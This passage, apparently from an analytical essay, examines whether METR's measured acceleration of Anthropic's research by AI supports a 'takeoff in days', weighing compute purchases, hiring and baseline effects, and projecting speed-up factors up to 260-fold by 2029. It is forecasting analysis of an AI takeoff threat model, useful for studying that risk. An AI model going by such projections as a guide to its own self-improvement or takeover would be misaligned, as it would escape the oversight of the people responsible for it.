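Extra chips may have caused some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to buy them more compute. Suppose their productivity and their compute both doubled. Greenblatt's formula then gives twice the progress, with 55% of it from extra labor and 45% from extra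 compute. If this split applied to all of the 80% that METR attributes to AI, extra labor would account for 44% of the total. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half.

This doesn't refute METR, because AI could still be the underlying reason for buying the chips. But it matters a lot for takeoff in days, because a developer can't double its stock of chips within a week. Only the 44% share of the twofold acceleration could continue without new hardware, and that share amounts to a speed-up of about 1.36 times.

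Hiring may also explain some of the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025. If its earlier pace was 25% below normal, a measured speed-up of 1.9 times shrinks to about 1.4 times.

Some errors could have the opposite effect. METR lists signs that a few growth rates had recently risen further. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's summary, adds that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. The direction of the change is therefore better established than its size. Other developers may be accelerating too, but no outside group has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

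### From a factor of 2 to a factor of 260

A takeoff that fits five years of progress into a week would require progress about 260 times faster than the current trend. The trend on the Capabilities Index is 14 points a year, so AI would have to gain 70 points in that week, or ten a day. At twice the trend, gaining ten points would take a little over four months.

Under Greenblatt's formula, a 260-fold overall speed-up with a fixed supply of chips for experiments requires about 110,000 times as much research labor. For a company with 2,000 researchers, that is equivalent to 220 million researchers, slightly more than Chan and colleagues' highest estimate of the workforce OpenAI's chips could support. The formula favors a fast takeoff because it assumes that more labor can make up for missing experiments without limit.

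The speed-up from AI could rise quickly from here, but two recent estimates aren't enough to show how quickly. Lifland and colleagues consider a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If the whole factor keeps growing by the same proportion every six months, it reaches 260 in about seven years. If instead AI's addition to the normal pace keeps growing by the same proportion (from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold every six months), the factor reaches about 3.5 in May 2027, 10 that November, 31 in May 2028, 106 in November 2028 and 260 in the spring of 2029.

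That second path would be alarmingly steep, and METR or another evaluator could detect it within a year, but it wouldn't produce a takeoff in days. AI would make five years' worth of progress in the first 13 months, and about a century's worth by the time the factor reached 260. For the climb to superintelligence to take only a week, the factor would have to jump from single digits to the hundreds almost as soon as AI took over the last of the research, before slower progress had brought AI most of the way there.
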